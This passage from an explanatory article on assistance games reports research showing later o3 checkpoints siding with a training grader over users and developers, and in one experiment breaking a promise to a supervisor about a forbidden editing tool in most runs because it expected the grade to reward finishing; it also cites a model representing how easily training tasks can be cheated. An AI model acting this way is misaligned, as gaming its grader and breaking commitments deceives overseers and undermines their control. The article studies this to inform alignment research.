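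They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented EU law. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The trend toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

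Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leaders want honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

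The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents. The larger effect therefore came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which made the model keep its word. In one run the researchers chose as an illustration, the model recalled that the leaders treat a broken commitment as a failure whether or not the task gets done. It reasoned that its grade would depend on passing the tests, made the promise and broke it. More information about what the developers wanted would not have helped in that run, because the model already had that information.

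The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The method compares the influence of particular parties, so some untested influence could be stronger than the grader's. It also doesn't show whether a model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. But o3 is not the only example. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has an internal representation of how easy it would be to cheat on a training task. Suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

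None of this is evidence about a robot built as the assistance game prescribes. Nobody gave o3 a belief over possible human rewards or trained it to maximise a reward that only a human knew. The theorems about assistance games assume that the robot shares the human's payoff, so the behaviour of a model with a different payoff can't refute them.

The results do matter for building such a robot, because AssistanceZero also learned from a program's score. In training, an assistant that learned to satisfy the scoring program would build the same houses as one that learned to serve the person. If the score favoured asking questions and accepting shutdown, both assistants would do that too. They would behave differently only when the scoring was absent or mistaken.

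### Does the shared reward assume the problem away?

Some AI safety researchers object that the assistance game leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is getting a machine to pursue the human's reward. The game's definition gives the robot that reward as its objective, but they say nobody knows how to do this with a real machine. They add that most of the remaining difficulty is in how the robot should update its belief about the reward, which the game leaves to the model of the human.

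In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell defends assistance games as mainly a tool for analysis. They can show which designs are likely to fail and what safe interaction with an advanced system should look like, but they don't give "a recipe for how to implement those targets". Hadfield-Menell said that designing a present-day system as the solution to an assistance game would not by itself meaningfully reduce the risk of human extinction, partly because current methods can't track uncertainty about goals well enough for systems capable of posing such a threat. The analysis does suggest where to invest, starting with better ways to estimate that uncertainty.

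This answers part of the objection. A target is useful even to someone who can't yet meet it, and this one is specific enough to test. A robot that meets it should change its behaviour when it learns something new about what people want, but not when it learns only what a grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues measured something close to this. The objection is stronger against the claim that misalignment comes entirely from missing information, because the late version of o3 had the information it needed about what its developers wanted and did something else.

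Aiming for a shared reward is more useful if getting close also helps, and the example of the old tin of tea suggests that it sometimes does. There was a 0.3 chance that throwing the tin out would lose the owner 1 unit of reward. Suppose she never makes mistakes, and the robot shares her reward but also gets an extra $c$ whenever it throws something out. Waiting for her answer gains the robot $0.3(1-c)$ more on average than acting at once, so it still defers to her as long as $c$ is less than 1.

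However, the robot's deference no longer shows that it shares her reward. With $c=0.9$, it asks about the tin exactly as a perfectly aligned robot would. If she stood to lose only 0.5 from a wrong decision, the aligned robot would still ask, but this robot would throw the tin away.
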